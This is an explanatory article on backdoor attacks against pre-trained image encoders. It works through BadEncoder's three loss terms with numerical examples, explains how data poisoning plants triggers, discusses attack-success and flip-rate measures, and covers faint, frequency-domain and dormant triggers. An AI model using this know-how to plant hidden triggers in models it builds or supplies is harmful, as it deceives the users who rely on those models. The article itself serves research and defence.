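# Backdoor attacks on pre-trained image encoders: patch, optimised and frequency-domain triggers

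## Image encoders, downstream classifiers and backdoors

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures of similar things, so a user who wants to sort photographs of traffic signs needs only a small classifier, called a downstream classifier, that takes the embeddings as input. A backdoor is a deliberate alteration of the encoder that makes it respond to a certain mark, called the trigger. The altered encoder gives any picture carrying the trigger an embedding typical of a class the attacker chose, whatever the picture shows. It still gives ordinary embeddings to pictures without the trigger, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

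Few users train their own image encoder, because good ones are expensive to train. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their captions. At Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 7 billion parameters and compressed it into a family of smaller ones for others to use off the shelf. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, observe that such costs push most users towards third-party encoders, often of uncertain origin. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that organisations become more vulnerable to tampering as they rely more on pre-trained models of any kind.

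### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. ResNet-50, a standard network design in computer vision, gives 2,048 per picture. To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The fraction equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so their lengths don't affect the score. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because they point the same way, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0 because they are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions score −1, the lowest possible value.

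Self-supervised learning produces useful embeddings without labels, and much of the research on backdoors has worked with one variety of it, contrastive learning. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). In each training step SimCLR takes a batch of *N* images and makes two altered copies of each, 2*N* in all. The alterations, or augmentations, are random: a crop stretched back to full size, a distortion of the colours, some blur. The encoder turns every copy into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns each embedding into a shorter vector *z*. For copies *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

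$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N}\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Training adjusts both networks to make this loss small over all such pairs. The index *k* runs over all 2*N* copies in the batch. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 except at *k* = *i*, where it equals 0 to remove the comparison of a copy with itself. The denominator therefore has one term for the partner copy *j* and one for each of the 2(*N* − 1) copies of other images. The exponential makes every term positive. A smaller temperature *τ* makes differences in similarity count for more. The negative logarithm turns a fraction near 1 into a loss near 0.

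A batch of two images gives four copies. With *τ* = 0.5, if copy *i* has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, and of 0.1 and 0 to the two copies of the other image, the fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the similarity to the partner drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 1.04. Real batches are far larger, and at Chen and colleagues' default of 4,096 images, the denominator for each pair includes 8,190 other copies. After training, they discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

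The augmentations largely decide what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone gave poor embeddings. They suspect this is because crops of one picture tend to share its colours, so a network can match them by colour without learning anything about the object. Distorting the colours prevents this. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) use the same logic for an attack in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Their trigger survives cropping and recolouring, so the encoder can match two copies of an image by the trigger just as well as by a dog's ear.

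BYOL and SimSiam pull the copies of one image together, as SimCLR does, but don't push other images away. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in missing parts of a picture. CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder. It forms all *N* × *N* pairings of image and caption from a batch of *N* captioned images, then raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the rest. Siméoni and colleagues place DINOv3 in the same broad line of work as the contrastive methods, though its training objective differs. Much of the early evidence on backdoors comes from SimCLR and its close relatives, often trained on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and it is not obvious in advance how much of it carries over to networks like DINOv3.

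### Three ways to build on an encoder

Adapting a pre-trained encoder to a new task takes the least compute when the user freezes it, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains a small classifier on its embeddings. Each labelled example passes through the encoder only once, and a single linear layer is often enough for the classifier. In 2020, a linear classifier on SimCLR embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard thousand-class test, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. DINOv3's makers designed it for this kind of use, with one frozen network serving many tasks.

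Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples, but it needs a text encoder trained together with the image encoder, as in CLIP. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. A new image gets the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Image encoders trained with text also supply the visual input of multimodal language models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of one such encoder, SigLIP 2, fill the top nine places in the ranking.

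Fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the user's own labelled pictures. It takes more computing and helps mainly when those pictures look different from the ones the encoder learned from. *AdapterTune* (2026) compares it with training only the classifier and with adapters, which are small trainable modules inside an otherwise frozen network. Adapters beat classifier-only training by 14.7 points on average and beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 settings. Full fine-tuning led by 1.2 to 4.6 points on house numbers and on food photographs with two of the networks. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues note in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) that fine-tuning remains common for encoders of moderate size and in specialised fields.

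A frozen encoder keeps any backdoor its supplier put into it, and so does the image encoder in a zero-shot classifier. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, which may or may not remove the backdoor.

### What a backdoor does

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoored encoder *f′* differs from a clean encoder *f*. For any ordinary image *x*, *f′(x)* stays close to *f(x)*, but *f′* maps an image carrying the trigger into the cluster of embeddings that belongs to the target class. The downstream classifier still works as designed, and it assigns the triggered image to the target class because the image's embedding lies in that cluster.

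*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attack on an encoder's weights with two goals, effectiveness and utility. Effectiveness means that downstream classifiers assign triggered images to the target class. Utility means that accuracy on ordinary images does not change, even on tasks the attacker has no interest in, because a user who saw accuracy fall on any task might look for another encoder.

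An encoder has no list of classes, so the attacker needs another way to specify a target class. An attacker who can alter the weights usually chooses a reference image of that class, such as a picture of a stop sign, perhaps from the internet, and modifies the encoder so that triggered images have embeddings close to that of the reference image. The attacker therefore has to guess what the encoder's users will want to classify, because a backdoor aimed at stop signs does not produce that label in a classifier for food.

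The attacker has to plant the backdoor and later put the trigger on the picture that the victim's system will classify. NIST treats this need for access at both training and test time as the distinguishing feature of backdoor attacks.

Triggers come in three families. A patch trigger is a small block of fixed pixels placed on the image, such as a white square in the bottom right corner. An optimised trigger is found by search. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), the attacker simulates contrastive training and tunes a trigger-generating network until its triggers still work after that training. A frequency-domain trigger strengthens or weakens chosen frequency components of the image, which adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image.

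### Who can plant one

NIST distinguishes model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, from data poisoning, in which the attacker controls only some of the training examples. Image encoders are vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

A dishonest provider has the most power because it chooses the network design, holds the pre-training data and runs the training, so it can build in the backdoor at any stage. *DSBA* (2026), an attack that fits its triggers to each picture, assumes this kind of attacker. A third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub, has the finished weights but may lack the pre-training data. This attacker instead uses a shadow dataset, a collection of unlabelled pictures that need not resemble the original ones. Jia and colleagues assume that neither the provider nor the republisher can see the user's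 labelled examples or interfere with training the downstream classifier.

An attacker who can only add images to the training data has much less knowledge and control. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, describe an attacker who puts altered pictures on public websites and waits for a data-collection script to pick some up. This attacker does not know the network design or the training settings and cannot check the result before release. The attack can still work at a low poisoning rate, which is the share of training images the attacker has altered. Saha and colleagues altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of their training set. Li and colleagues assume an attacker with similarly little knowledge and a poisoning rate of at most 1%.

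Choosing a trusted supplier also protects least against an attacker who poisons the training data. Both *BadEncoder* and *DSBA* state that their attacks apply only when the user takes an encoder from an untrusted source, but a poisoned training set can put a backdoor into an encoder whose provider is honest and unaware of it. Checking the data by eye is impractical. Saha and colleagues cite an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram pictures and estimate that inspecting such a collection would cost about as much as labelling it. The provider's ordinary tests may also miss the backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked CLIP-style models through captioned images from the internet, in datasets of 3 million and 15 million examples, and none of the resulting models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy.

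### Measuring success

To judge whether an attack has met the utility goal, researchers build one downstream classifier on the clean encoder and another on the altered one. They then compare the two classifiers' clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test images without a trigger. Effectiveness is measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images with the trigger added that the classifier built on the altered encoder assigns to the target class.

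Raw attack success rate (ASR) is easy to misread. In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 pictures of digits, 300 of which show a one, and the attacker's target class is "one".

| | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| True ones that get "one" with the trigger (of 300) | 280 | 295 |
| Other digits that get "one" with the trigger (of 700) | 70 | 685 |
| Other digits that got "one" even without it (of 700) | 60 | 60 |
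| ASR | 35% | 98% |
| Flip rate | 1.4% | 89.3% |

The clean encoder has no backdoor, yet its attack success rate (ASR) is 35%. Of the 350 pictures counted as successes, 280 show the digit one, and the classifier labels them correctly. It would have misclassified most of the other 70 even without the trigger.

Jia and colleagues report a baseline attack success rate (ASR), which is the rate for the same triggered pictures with a clean encoder. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the baseline was 37.53% for one encoder and 46.11% for another, because the target digit was the most common one in the dataset. The clean classifiers got fewer than 60% of ordinary SVHN pictures right, so they presumably put many other digits in that class too. The baseline was close to chance on STL10, which has ten classes (10.38%), and on a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign (2.79%).

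Readers therefore need the number of classes to interpret an ASR. When Li and colleagues tested an older poisoning attack with its patch fixed in one corner, they measured an ASR of about 11% on ten classes and 1.2% on a hundred. Both figures are close to chance, so the attack failed. Saha and colleagues compare clean and poisoned encoders by counting false positives, which are pictures of something else that the classifier assigns to the target class. With "Rottweiler" as the target and MoCo v2 as the training method, patched pictures produced 25 false positives on a clean encoder and 458 on the poisoned one.

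Jin and colleagues use a stricter measure, the flip rate. It counts only pictures that do not belong to the target class, that the classifier did not assign to it before, and that move there when the trigger appears:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{\text{true class}\neq t,\ \text{prediction without trigger}\neq t,\ \text{prediction with trigger}=t\}}{\#\{\text{true class}\neq t\}}$$

where *t* is the target class. The gap between the two measures can be enormous. On tissue images with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, Jin and colleagues measured an ASR of 57.02% for an earlier attack whose target was "no tumour". Its flip rate was 1.89%.

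Even a perfect backdoor can have a flip rate below 100%, because pictures that the classifier already put in the target class by mistake count in the denominator but never in the numerator. In the invented example, the highest possible rate is 640 out of 700, or 91.4%. A trigger can also flip a picture without any backdoor, for example by covering the part that identified the object. The table shows ten such flips on the clean encoder, so the flip rate, too, is easier to interpret next to the figure for a clean encoder.

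## How tampering with the weights plants a backdoor

An attacker who has a trained encoder's weights can plant a backdoor by training the network a little further. The extra training needs no labels, and the attacker never touches the user's data or classifier. The best-known such attack is BadEncoder, from the 2021 paper in which Jia and colleagues set out the goals of effectiveness and utility. Later attackers changed the trigger or added conditions, but much of their work still follows BadEncoder's method. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a shortened version of this method as the general way to backdoor a pre-trained encoder, and they study it in text encoders.

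### The three loss terms

The attacker begins with two copies of the clean encoder. One copy, *f*, stays as it is and serves for comparison. Training turns the other copy, *f′*, into the backdoored encoder. The attacker also needs a shadow dataset *D* of unlabelled pictures, a trigger *e* and a reference image *r* of the target class. If *x* ⊕ *e* stands for picture *x* with the trigger on it, the three terms for a single reference image are

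$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

and training minimises their weighted sum:

$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

Here |*D*| is the number of shadow pictures and sim is cosine similarity. The minus signs make high similarity give a low loss, so each term is at best −1. Jia and colleagues set both weights, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, to 1 by default.

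*L*₀ creates the backdoor. It falls as the embeddings of triggered pictures get closer to the reference image's embedding. Without *L*₀, training would leave *f′* unchanged, because *f′* starts out identical to *f* and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are therefore already at their minimum.

*L*₁ stops the reference image's embedding from drifting. The altered encoder produces both of the embeddings compared in *L*₀, so training can lower *L*₀ by moving the triggered pictures' embeddings towards the reference image's, as the attacker intends, or by moving the reference image's embedding towards theirs. In the second case the embeddings match, but a reference picture of a truck may no longer have a truck's embedding. The user's classifier would then give triggered pictures whatever label it gives to the moved embedding.

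*L*₂ protects ordinary pictures. The crudest way to lower *L*₀ is to give every picture the reference image's embedding, with or without the trigger, which would make the encoder useless. Jia and colleagues add that, in zero-shot classification, the vectors for the class descriptions don't change because the attack alters only the image encoder. An ordinary picture whose embedding has moved could therefore end up closest to the wrong description.

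Some later attacks omit *L*₁. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, pull the embeddings of triggered pictures towards *f(r)*, the embedding that the untouched encoder gives the target picture. Because *f(r)* is fixed during training, they don't need *L*₁ to hold it in place.

Jia and colleagues minimise the sum by drawing 256 shadow pictures at a time, computing *L* and its gradient, and shifting the weights of *f′* slightly in the direction that lowers *L*. They make 200 passes through the shadow dataset. For *L*₁, they give *f′* a newly augmented copy of the reference image each time, so that a cropped or recoloured truck should also keep a truck's embedding. An attacker with several target classes uses a different trigger for each, and *L*₀ and *L*₁ become averages over all the reference images.

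### A worked example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the reference image is a truck with the embedding (1, 0), and the shadow dataset holds a single picture, a dog with the embedding (0, 1). In the clean encoder, adding the trigger, a white square, barely changes the dog's embedding, which becomes (0.1, 0.995). Training moves the triggered dog's embedding to (0.98, 0.2) and leaves the other two embeddings unchanged.

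The last two columns of the table show ways in which the training could go wrong.

| | Clean encoder | Working backdoor | Everything at the truck | Truck moved to the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (reference) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.995) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dog with trigger | (0.1, 0.995) | (0.98, 0.2) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.995) |
| *L*₀ | −0.10 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
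| *L*₁ | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| *L*₂ | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | −2.10 | −2.98 | −2.00 | −2.10 |

All the vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, so each one's cosine similarity to the truck at (1, 0) is its first coordinate. The working backdoor lowers *L*₀ from −0.10 to −0.98 without raising the other terms, and its total is close to the minimum of −3.

Both failures have a slightly better *L*₀ than the working backdoor. If the attacker left out *L*₂, the encoder that puts everything at the truck would score −2.00, better than the working backdoor's −1.98. With *L*₂ included, it scores worse than the clean encoder. If the attacker left out *L*₁ instead, the encoder that moves the truck to the dog would also score −2.00, against −1.98 for the working backdoor. With all three terms, that encoder does no better than the clean one.

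Now a user trains a classifier on the backdoored encoder. All the training pictures are clean: trucks with embeddings near (1, 0) and dogs with embeddings near (0, 1). One simple classifier that fits them computes a score from an embedding (*u*₁, *u*₂) and converts it into a probability:

$$s=5(u_1-u_2),\qquad P(\text{truck})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The classifier gives the clean truck a 99.3% probability of being a truck and the clean dog 0.7%. With the clean encoder, the triggered dog would get a score of −4.48 and a probability of 1.1%. With the backdoored encoder, it gets a score of 3.9 and a 98% probability of being a truck, the attacker's class, even though the classifier has never processed a picture with a white square.

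In the example, one point can move while the others stay put, but a network uses the same weights for every picture. A change that moves triggered dogs will tend to shift ordinary dogs, birds and ships as well, so the attacker has to compute *L*₂ over thousands of varied pictures.

### Results on small pictures

For their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained their own clean encoders, using SimCLR and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained one on CIFAR10 and another on STL10, two ten-class datasets of animals and vehicles, with all pictures resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the bottom right corner, covering about a tenth of the picture. The shadow dataset was 50,000 pictures from the encoder's own training data, and the attacker had one reference image from the internet.

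They then built classifiers on each encoder for the tasks it had not been trained on, including house numbers (SVHN) and the 43 kinds of traffic sign. Each classifier was a small network with two hidden layers.

| Encoder's training data | Downstream task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
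| CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL10 | Traffic signs | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

The high baselines on SVHN, where the target digit is the most common one, matter little here. At an ASR of 99.14%, fewer than one in a hundred triggered pictures is classified outside the target class, so the trigger must have changed the predictions for nearly all the other digits.

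Jia and colleagues also measured accuracy on tasks that the attacker had not targeted. Across all 18 combinations of encoder, target and task, accuracy fell by at most 0.67 points. On SVHN it rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points. They suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for SVHN's noisy pictures, many of which contain distracting digits beside the one to be classified. A user who had both the clean and backdoored encoders could tell them apart by their accuracy on SVHN, where the backdoored one does better.

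The user's choices in training the classifier made little difference to the ASR. Jia and colleagues varied the classifier's size, its learning rate and the length of its training, with STL10 as the task. The ASR fell below 99% only once, to 93.96%, at ten times the usual learning rate.

One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues used a white, a green and a purple square, each in a different position, to target three STL10 classes at once, and the ASR was at least 99.73% for each class. In another test, each square targeted a different downstream task, and the ASR was 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on both SVHN and STL10.

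An older method, the Latent Backdoor Attack, did far worse than BadEncoder in the same setting. It plants the backdoor in a complete classifier built on the encoder, so it needs labelled examples from the user's task. Jia and colleagues let it use up to half of the test pictures from the other classes, but its ASR never exceeded 24.16%, while BadEncoder's stayed above 98%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they gave the older method only one picture of the target class, though an attacker who cannot see the user's task would rarely have more than a few.

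### What happens without each term

Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on the CIFAR10 encoder, with STL10 as the task, leaving out one term at a time. With all three terms, the ASR was 99.73% and the clean accuracy was 76.18%.

Without *L*₀, the ASR dropped to 9.48%. A clean encoder gives 10.38%, so this encoder had no backdoor. Without *L*₂, clean accuracy fell to 50.08% because nothing preserved the encoder's performance on ordinary pictures. The ASR was only 9.09% because the user's classifier had become so poor that it misclassified the reference image.

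Leaving out *L*₁ did less harm. The ASR fell to 59.15% and accuracy hardly changed. The reference image may have drifted to the edge of the region the classifier treats as "truck", so triggered images landed on both sides of the boundary.

The exact weights matter less than the presence of the terms. The attack worked once *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ were above certain thresholds. *λ*₁ could rise to 10 without harm, but the ASR began to fall once *λ*₂ exceeded about 1. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the shadow dataset, which is far larger than the set of reference images. Preserving the features of 50,000 images restricts the network much more than preserving those of one, even though both terms are averages and the dataset's size alone does not give *L*₂ more weight.

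### The reference image can fail

BadEncoder links the trigger to a reference image, such as a picture of a truck, and only the user's classifier links that image to the label "truck". If the classifier gives the reference image the wrong label, it gives the triggered images the same wrong label.

Jia and colleagues tested this with three pictures of trucks from the internet, again with STL10 as the task. The first gave an ASR of 99.73%, the second 11.64% and the third 0.23%. The classifier recognised the first truck and misclassified the other two. The third ASR is far below the 10.38% for a clean encoder, because with that reference image even real trucks were misclassified when they carried the trigger. The backdoor evidently worked but led to the wrong class.

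All the high success rates in the table above therefore depend on the backdoored classifier labelling the reference images correctly, and Jia and colleagues state that they used such images. The attacker cannot check this directly because they have no access to the user's classifier or labelled data. Rehearsing the attack on a public dataset of similar pictures would help, and an attacker can discard failed attempts. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) ran BadEncoder's published code and kept only encoders that allowed an ASR above 99% and an accuracy above 70%. Tests on encoders chosen this way give little indication of how often the attack fails.

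Using several reference images is a simpler remedy. With all three trucks, the ASR returned to 99.24%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier recognises at least one of the reference images.

This is probably too strong as a general rule. If the reference images keep their embeddings, *L*₀ is lowest when the embeddings of triggered pictures point in the average direction of the reference embeddings. In the two-dimensional example, one reference image at (1, 0) and two misleading ones at (0, 1) would move triggered pictures towards (0.45, 0.89), which the classifier labels "dog". In real embeddings, with hundreds of dimensions and ten classes, two misleading references do not necessarily point in the same direction, and in this test they did not spoil the attack. The test covers only one set of three trucks.

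The attack in *DSBA* computes the mean embedding of three to five reference images and tries to give triggered images that embedding. It uses more reference images when their embeddings differ more from one another.

Because the attack aims at a single point, the embeddings of triggered pictures crowd together whatever the pictures show, while those of real trucks differ from one another. *DSBA* plotted the embeddings from a BadEncoder attack, and the triggered and clean pictures formed two distinct clusters. A defender can look for such a cluster, so a later attack called DRUPE spreads out the embeddings of triggered pictures to avoid forming one.

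### Shadow data from elsewhere

Jia and colleagues tested how much it matters when a republisher lacks the encoder's training pictures by attacking the CIFAR10 encoder with three shadow datasets of 10,000 pictures each. The first came from the encoder's training data, the second contained CIFAR10 pictures outside that data, and the third contained photographs of food.

| Downstream task | ASR, training pictures | ASR, other CIFAR10 pictures | ASR, food photographs | ASR, clean encoder |
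|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.19% | 97.52% | 93.27% | 2.79% |
| SVHN | 98.30% | 98.06% | 84.80% | 37.53% |
| STL10 | 99.55% | 99.43% | 98.15% | 10.38% |

Whether the encoder had trained on the shadow pictures made almost no difference. Using food photographs instead lowered the attack success rate by 1.4 to 13.5 points. On SVHN, a clean encoder already puts 37.53% of triggered pictures in the target class, so the backdoor may account for as little as 47 of the 84.8 points. Even then, it would have moved about three-quarters of the remaining pictures into that class.

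Clean accuracy also changed little with the unfamiliar shadow data. On STL10 it was 75.99%, against 76.14% for the clean encoder, even though training computed *L*₂ only on food images. Holding the embeddings of 10,000 varied photographs in place apparently constrains the weights enough to preserve accuracy on other kinds of images.

The shadow dataset does not have to be large either. In these small experiments, the attack worked well once the shadow dataset had about a fifth as many pictures as the encoder's training data. Liu and Zhang used just 5,000 photographs for their own attack on much bigger encoders. The republisher's lack of training data is therefore a weak safeguard.

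### Fainter triggers and larger encoders

BadEncoder's original trigger, a white square, is easy to see. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept BadEncoder's three loss terms but replaced the square with less conspicuous triggers from earlier work. Over six combinations of encoder and task, slightly warping the picture gave an average ASR of 10.93%, and two Instagram-style colour filters gave 25.90% and 21.46%. A frequency-domain trigger averaged 29.32%, but its ASR varied widely, with 97.95% on traffic signs using the CIFAR10 encoder and 3.32% on SVHN using the STL10 encoder.

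Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the encoder's original training. Contrastive learning teaches the encoder to ignore changes of colour, for instance, so it also tends to ignore a trigger that only changes the picture's colours. They prove this for a perfectly trained encoder, which gives identical embeddings to all augmented copies of a picture. A trigger that is one of the augmentations therefore cannot change the picture's embedding.

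The proof holds only if the encoder stays perfectly invariant to the augmentations. An attacker who retrains the weights can destroy that invariance, though this may harm the encoder's ordinary performance. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason why such triggers are hard to plant. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a faint trigger can work with the same three terms. They optimised one to differ from the augmentations, and it had an average ASR of 99.09%.

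The attack's success can also depend on the encoder's size and type. Liu and Zhang tried BadEncoder on two large encoders that supply the visual input of multimodal language models. They asked the language model to caption triggered pictures and counted a success when the caption mentioned the main content of the target picture. The ASR was 99% or more on all five test sets for one encoder, EVA, but averaged 2.2% for a large version of CLIP. After the attack, the CLIP encoder's embeddings of clean pictures had an average similarity of only about 0.55 to the original encoder's, and the language model's performance on clean pictures collapsed.

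The tests differ in several ways from those of 2021, in which Jia and colleagues reported rates above 99% on a CLIP encoder from OpenAI, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other. Jia and colleagues used classifiers, which need only the right label, whereas a language model receives a far more detailed output from the encoder, sometimes more than 40,000 numbers per picture. Liu and Zhang also limited the white patch to the same total strength as a barely visible noise pattern.

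They suspect that CLIP did not have enough capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because their own attack succeeded every time on the same encoder and kept the similarity for clean pictures at about 0.95. Their attack first searches for a faint noise pattern that already pushes pictures towards the target in the clean encoder, and only then changes the weights. The weights therefore need to change less, which does less damage to how the encoder represents ordinary pictures.

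More recent work has also changed when the backdoor becomes active. In the November 2026 attack by Jin and colleagues, the attacker first trains the encoder to respond to the trigger, then trains it to stop responding while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. The published encoder no longer reacts to the trigger, but when the user fine-tunes it on clean pictures, the backdoor returns, with an ASR of up to 97%. Unlike BadEncoder, this attack requires labelled pictures from a task like the user's.

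## How poisoned training images plant a backdoor

An attacker who can only add pictures to the training data cannot change the loss function, and the pictures have no labels to falsify. In the usual attack, the attacker puts the trigger on a few hundred pictures of the target class, and the encoder learns to associate the trigger with that class during the victim's ordinary training.

Suppose the target class is "truck". Training makes two augmented copies of each truck image that carries the trigger and pulls their embeddings together. One copy may show the trigger and a piece of road, the other the truck's cab. The trigger appears only on truck images, so every such pair links it to trucks. If the link becomes strong enough, a dog image with the trigger gets an embedding among those of trucks. The attacker doesn't need BadEncoder's fixed reference embedding, because the many clean truck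 images in the training data keep the truck embeddings in place. But the attacker has to know that the chosen images show trucks, which amounts to having labels for a few hundred images when the victim has none.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe contrastive training as a combination of two pressures. Alignment means that copies of the same picture get nearby embeddings. Uniformity means that the embeddings of all pictures, scaled to length 1, spread evenly over a sphere. They measure the two with

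$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

where *x*⁺ is a second augmented copy of picture *x*, *y* is an independently drawn picture, 𝔼 is an average over the data and *t* is a positive constant. Lower values are better for both. With *t* = 2, a pair of pictures with identical embeddings adds 1 to the average inside the logarithm, and a pair at right angles adds only 0.018.

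Wang and Isola prove that a loss like SimCLR's splits into two terms as the number of other pictures in each comparison grows without limit. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity, if an encoder can achieve it, minimises the second. No encoder can achieve both on a finite set of pictures, so training produces a compromise between them. Alignment plants the backdoor, while uniformity partly works against it.

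### The cross term

Li and colleagues model the first effect in their paper on CTRL, an attack with a frequency-domain trigger. Let *x* be a clean truck, *e* the trigger and *f* an encoder whose embeddings have length 1. They assume that the embedding of the triggered truck is a mix of the truck's and the trigger's:

$$f(x\oplus e)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(e)$$

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Training compares two augmented copies of the triggered truck, and their similarity expands to

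$$(1-\alpha)^2f(x)^\top f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(e)^\top f(e^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)^\top f(e^+)+f(e)^\top f(x^+)\big)$$

The first term compares the truck with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last, the cross term, compares the truck with the trigger.

If *α* = 0.3 and the encoder already gives copies of the same thing identical embeddings, the first two terms add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, their maximum. The cross term is 0.42 times the similarity between the truck and trigger embeddings, so the total is 0.58 if the two are at right angles and reaches 1 only if they coincide. In this model, training can increase the total only by moving the two embeddings closer together.

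The same expansion gives a lower bound. Li and colleagues assume that after training, two copies of a picture, triggered or not, have a similarity of at least 1 − *ε* for some small *ε*, and that augmentations leave the trigger's embedding unchanged. The first two terms can contribute at most (1 − *α*)² + *α*², so the cross term has to supply the rest, which requires

$$f(x)^\top f(e)\geq 1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

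Now the attacker puts the trigger on a dog, *y*. The similarity between the triggered dog and a truck has one part that comes from the dog and another that comes from the trigger. Uniformity makes the dog's part zero on average, because evenly spread vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly all at right angles. The trigger's part remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y\oplus e)^\top f(x)\big]\geq\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

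With *ε* = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 at *α* = 0.1 and 0.26 at *α* = 0.3. It peaks at 0.68 near *α* = 0.84 and is below zero by *α* = 0.98.

A positive bound does not guarantee a successful attack. If the trigger's embedding coincides with the truck's, the dog image with the trigger has a similarity of *α* to trucks and about 1 − *α* to dogs. At *α* = 0.3, the image is still more similar to dogs, so a classifier would probably label it as a dog.

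### Where the mixing assumption fails

Li and colleagues note that the mixing assumption holds only approximately, for encoders that show "linear mixability". Neural networks are not generally linear. For example, a patch that hides the truck's cab removes content as well as adding it, and a faint pattern may have almost no effect until it reaches a certain strength.

The derivation also leaves out the division by vector lengths in cosine similarity. The truck's and the trigger's embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and a mix of the two lies inside it unless they coincide. At *α* = 0.3, with the two embeddings at right angles, the mix has a length of 0.76. After dividing by the lengths, two identical mixes score 1 however far apart the truck and trigger are, so part of the pressure in the derivation comes from omitting this step.

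The pressure returns when the two copies contain different amounts of the trigger. If the trigger's weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.8 in the other, the copies have a cosine similarity of 0.47 when truck and trigger are at right angles, and 0.92 when truck and trigger have a similarity of 0.8. Random cropping constantly produces such unequal pairs when the trigger is a small patch. The cross term therefore seems to identify a real effect, but the bound's exact values are unreliable.

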